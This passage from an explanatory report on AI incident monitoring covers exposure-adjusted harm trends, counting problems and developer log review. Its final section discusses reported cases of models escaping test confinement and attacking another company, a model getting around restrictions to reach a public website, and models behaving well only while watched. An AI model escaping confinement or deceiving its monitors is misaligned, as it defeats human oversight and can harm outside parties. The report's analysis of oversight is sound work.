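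In the study, 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. Much of this difference follows from the method, because the researchers counted how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance. The incidents also date back to 2020, before the AI Act existed, and the researchers searched news reports for keywords instead of examining companies' records. The results show that evidence of monitoring seldom becomes public, but they don't measure how often companies break the law.

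A rising count of incidents is also hard to interpret, because wider use, more press attention and more dangerous systems can all cause it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate exposure from the rate of harm. Analysts first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate how exposure and harm changed between two periods. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if both rise.

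The main example concerns Americans who turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm to count is a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Six times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
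| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation, while the total number of bad responses still rose because many more people used them. Someone who saw only the database would conclude that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. Its 12 entries for 2025 also aren't comparable harms, since six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests, and three are general accounts, such as OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

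The totals in the millions are much less reliable than the direction of the change. They combine ChatGPT's user numbers and web-traffic shares with the rates OpenAI published for its own models, and assume that other companies' chatbots and users behave similarly. OpenAI measured the rate of bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so applying it to every conversation about self-harm probably exaggerates the total. The researchers' calculation gives a 59 percent chance that the trend was mitigating and a 10 percent chance that it was escalating, with the remaining 31 percent inconclusive.

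Annual totals would also hide a short-lived fault like the one in the GPT-4o update. That fault lasted less than a week, so even a sharp rise in harm would have little effect on a comparison of 2024 with 2025.

### Where the comparison with cars and devices breaks down

General-purpose AI has no natural unit of exposure like miles for cars or patients for implants. Suppose a model handles 100 million tasks in a year, taking 10 actions per task, and causes 100 harms. The next year, its successor handles the same number of tasks, taking 200 actions per task, and causes 400 harms. The risk per task has quadrupled, but the risk per action has fallen by 80 percent. A person deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know the risk per task, while an engineer comparing the reliability of individual steps may want the risk per action.

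Harms are also hard to count. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as thousands of unauthorized actions. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with how to count a fault that recurs or harms many people through different products. They found that the AI Incident Database has several classification schemes but that nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

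Each company may also see only part of a pattern. A developer can sell access to its model to many firms, which build it into their own products. Suppose a fault causes 40 harms in a year, spread evenly over 20 firms, and people report 10 percent of the harms. Each firm receives an average of 0.2 reports and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The developer would have four reports if every firm passed on what it received.

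Developers have one advantage over device makers, because they can search the conversations on their own servers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers use fast filters during conversations, slower checks of whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. This can reveal dangerous answers that nobody reports, but not what the user did afterwards, and privacy limits how much a company may keep and read. A developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor the copies other people run or withdraw them as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

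People who deliberately misuse AI can adapt to a fix. A criminal whose request a chatbot refuses can rephrase it or switch to another model, whereas a flooded road doesn't change in response to a robotaxi's new software. If a safeguard has a 90 percent chance of stopping each harmful request, independent of earlier attempts, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule of three also fails here because it assumes a constant rate of harm, and that rate can rise when one person publishes a method that thousands of others copy.

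Misuse accounts for a large share of recorded incidents. When Mumtaz and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, their sample fell from 1,123 incidents to 568. The pragmatic framework could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported.

Models that a company uses only internally create the largest gap in the public record. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public doesn't see these summaries. When KQED wrote about the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its confinement. Their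 competitors may have had no such failures or may not have disclosed them, so a simple count of disclosures would make OpenAI and Anthropic look the least safe whether or not they are.

### When the first failure could be catastrophic

All the repairs described so far came after at least one failure. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, the first failure could kill a huge number of people or leave nobody able to correct the system, and a fast rollback would not help.

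Supporters of iterative deployment reply that smaller failures will come first. OpenAI expects progress to be continuous, in which case a model slightly too weak to cause a catastrophe should cause lesser harms of the same kind. The Hugging Face breach fits this expectation because it showed that models could escape a test and attack another company, and it killed no one.

The protection such warnings give depends on how often people report them. Suppose a catastrophe would follow an average of ten smaller failures that have the same cause but occur independently. If people recognize and report one in ten of these failures, the chance of at least one report is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent. If they report half, it is over 99 percent. But if there is only one smaller failure on average, a 50 percent reporting rate gives only a 39 percent chance of any warning.

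The reply therefore assumes that abilities grow gradually, that the smaller failures share a cause with the large one, and that somebody recognizes them in time. It also assumes that the developer then acts and that the repair still works on stronger models. The events of 2026 give reason to doubt that companies will apply each lesson widely enough. OpenAI had seen its long-running model get around restrictions and reach a public website, and had restored access with new safeguards several weeks before 20 July. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. OpenAI's warning probably came before the breach, but it did not prevent other models from escaping a different test. After the breach, OpenAI said that it needed better monitoring during internal testing.

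The objection assumes a failure that is too large to recover from and that could happen without enough recognizable warnings. A sudden gain in ability could prevent such warnings. If earlier models can't help to make a biological weapon at all, billions of harmless conversations with them provide almost no evidence about a model that can. Deception could also prevent warnings, if a model behaved well while people were watching and misbehaved only when it could succeed. More monitoring of ordinary use would then record more good behavior without giving any warning.

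The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle the matter, because both sides expect a clean record until the first one. Tests before release can provide some of the missing evidence by giving a model a chance to do something dangerous under controlled conditions. The Hugging Face breach shows that these tests also need secure confinement, because the models caused the harm during a test, before OpenAI had released the most capable of them.
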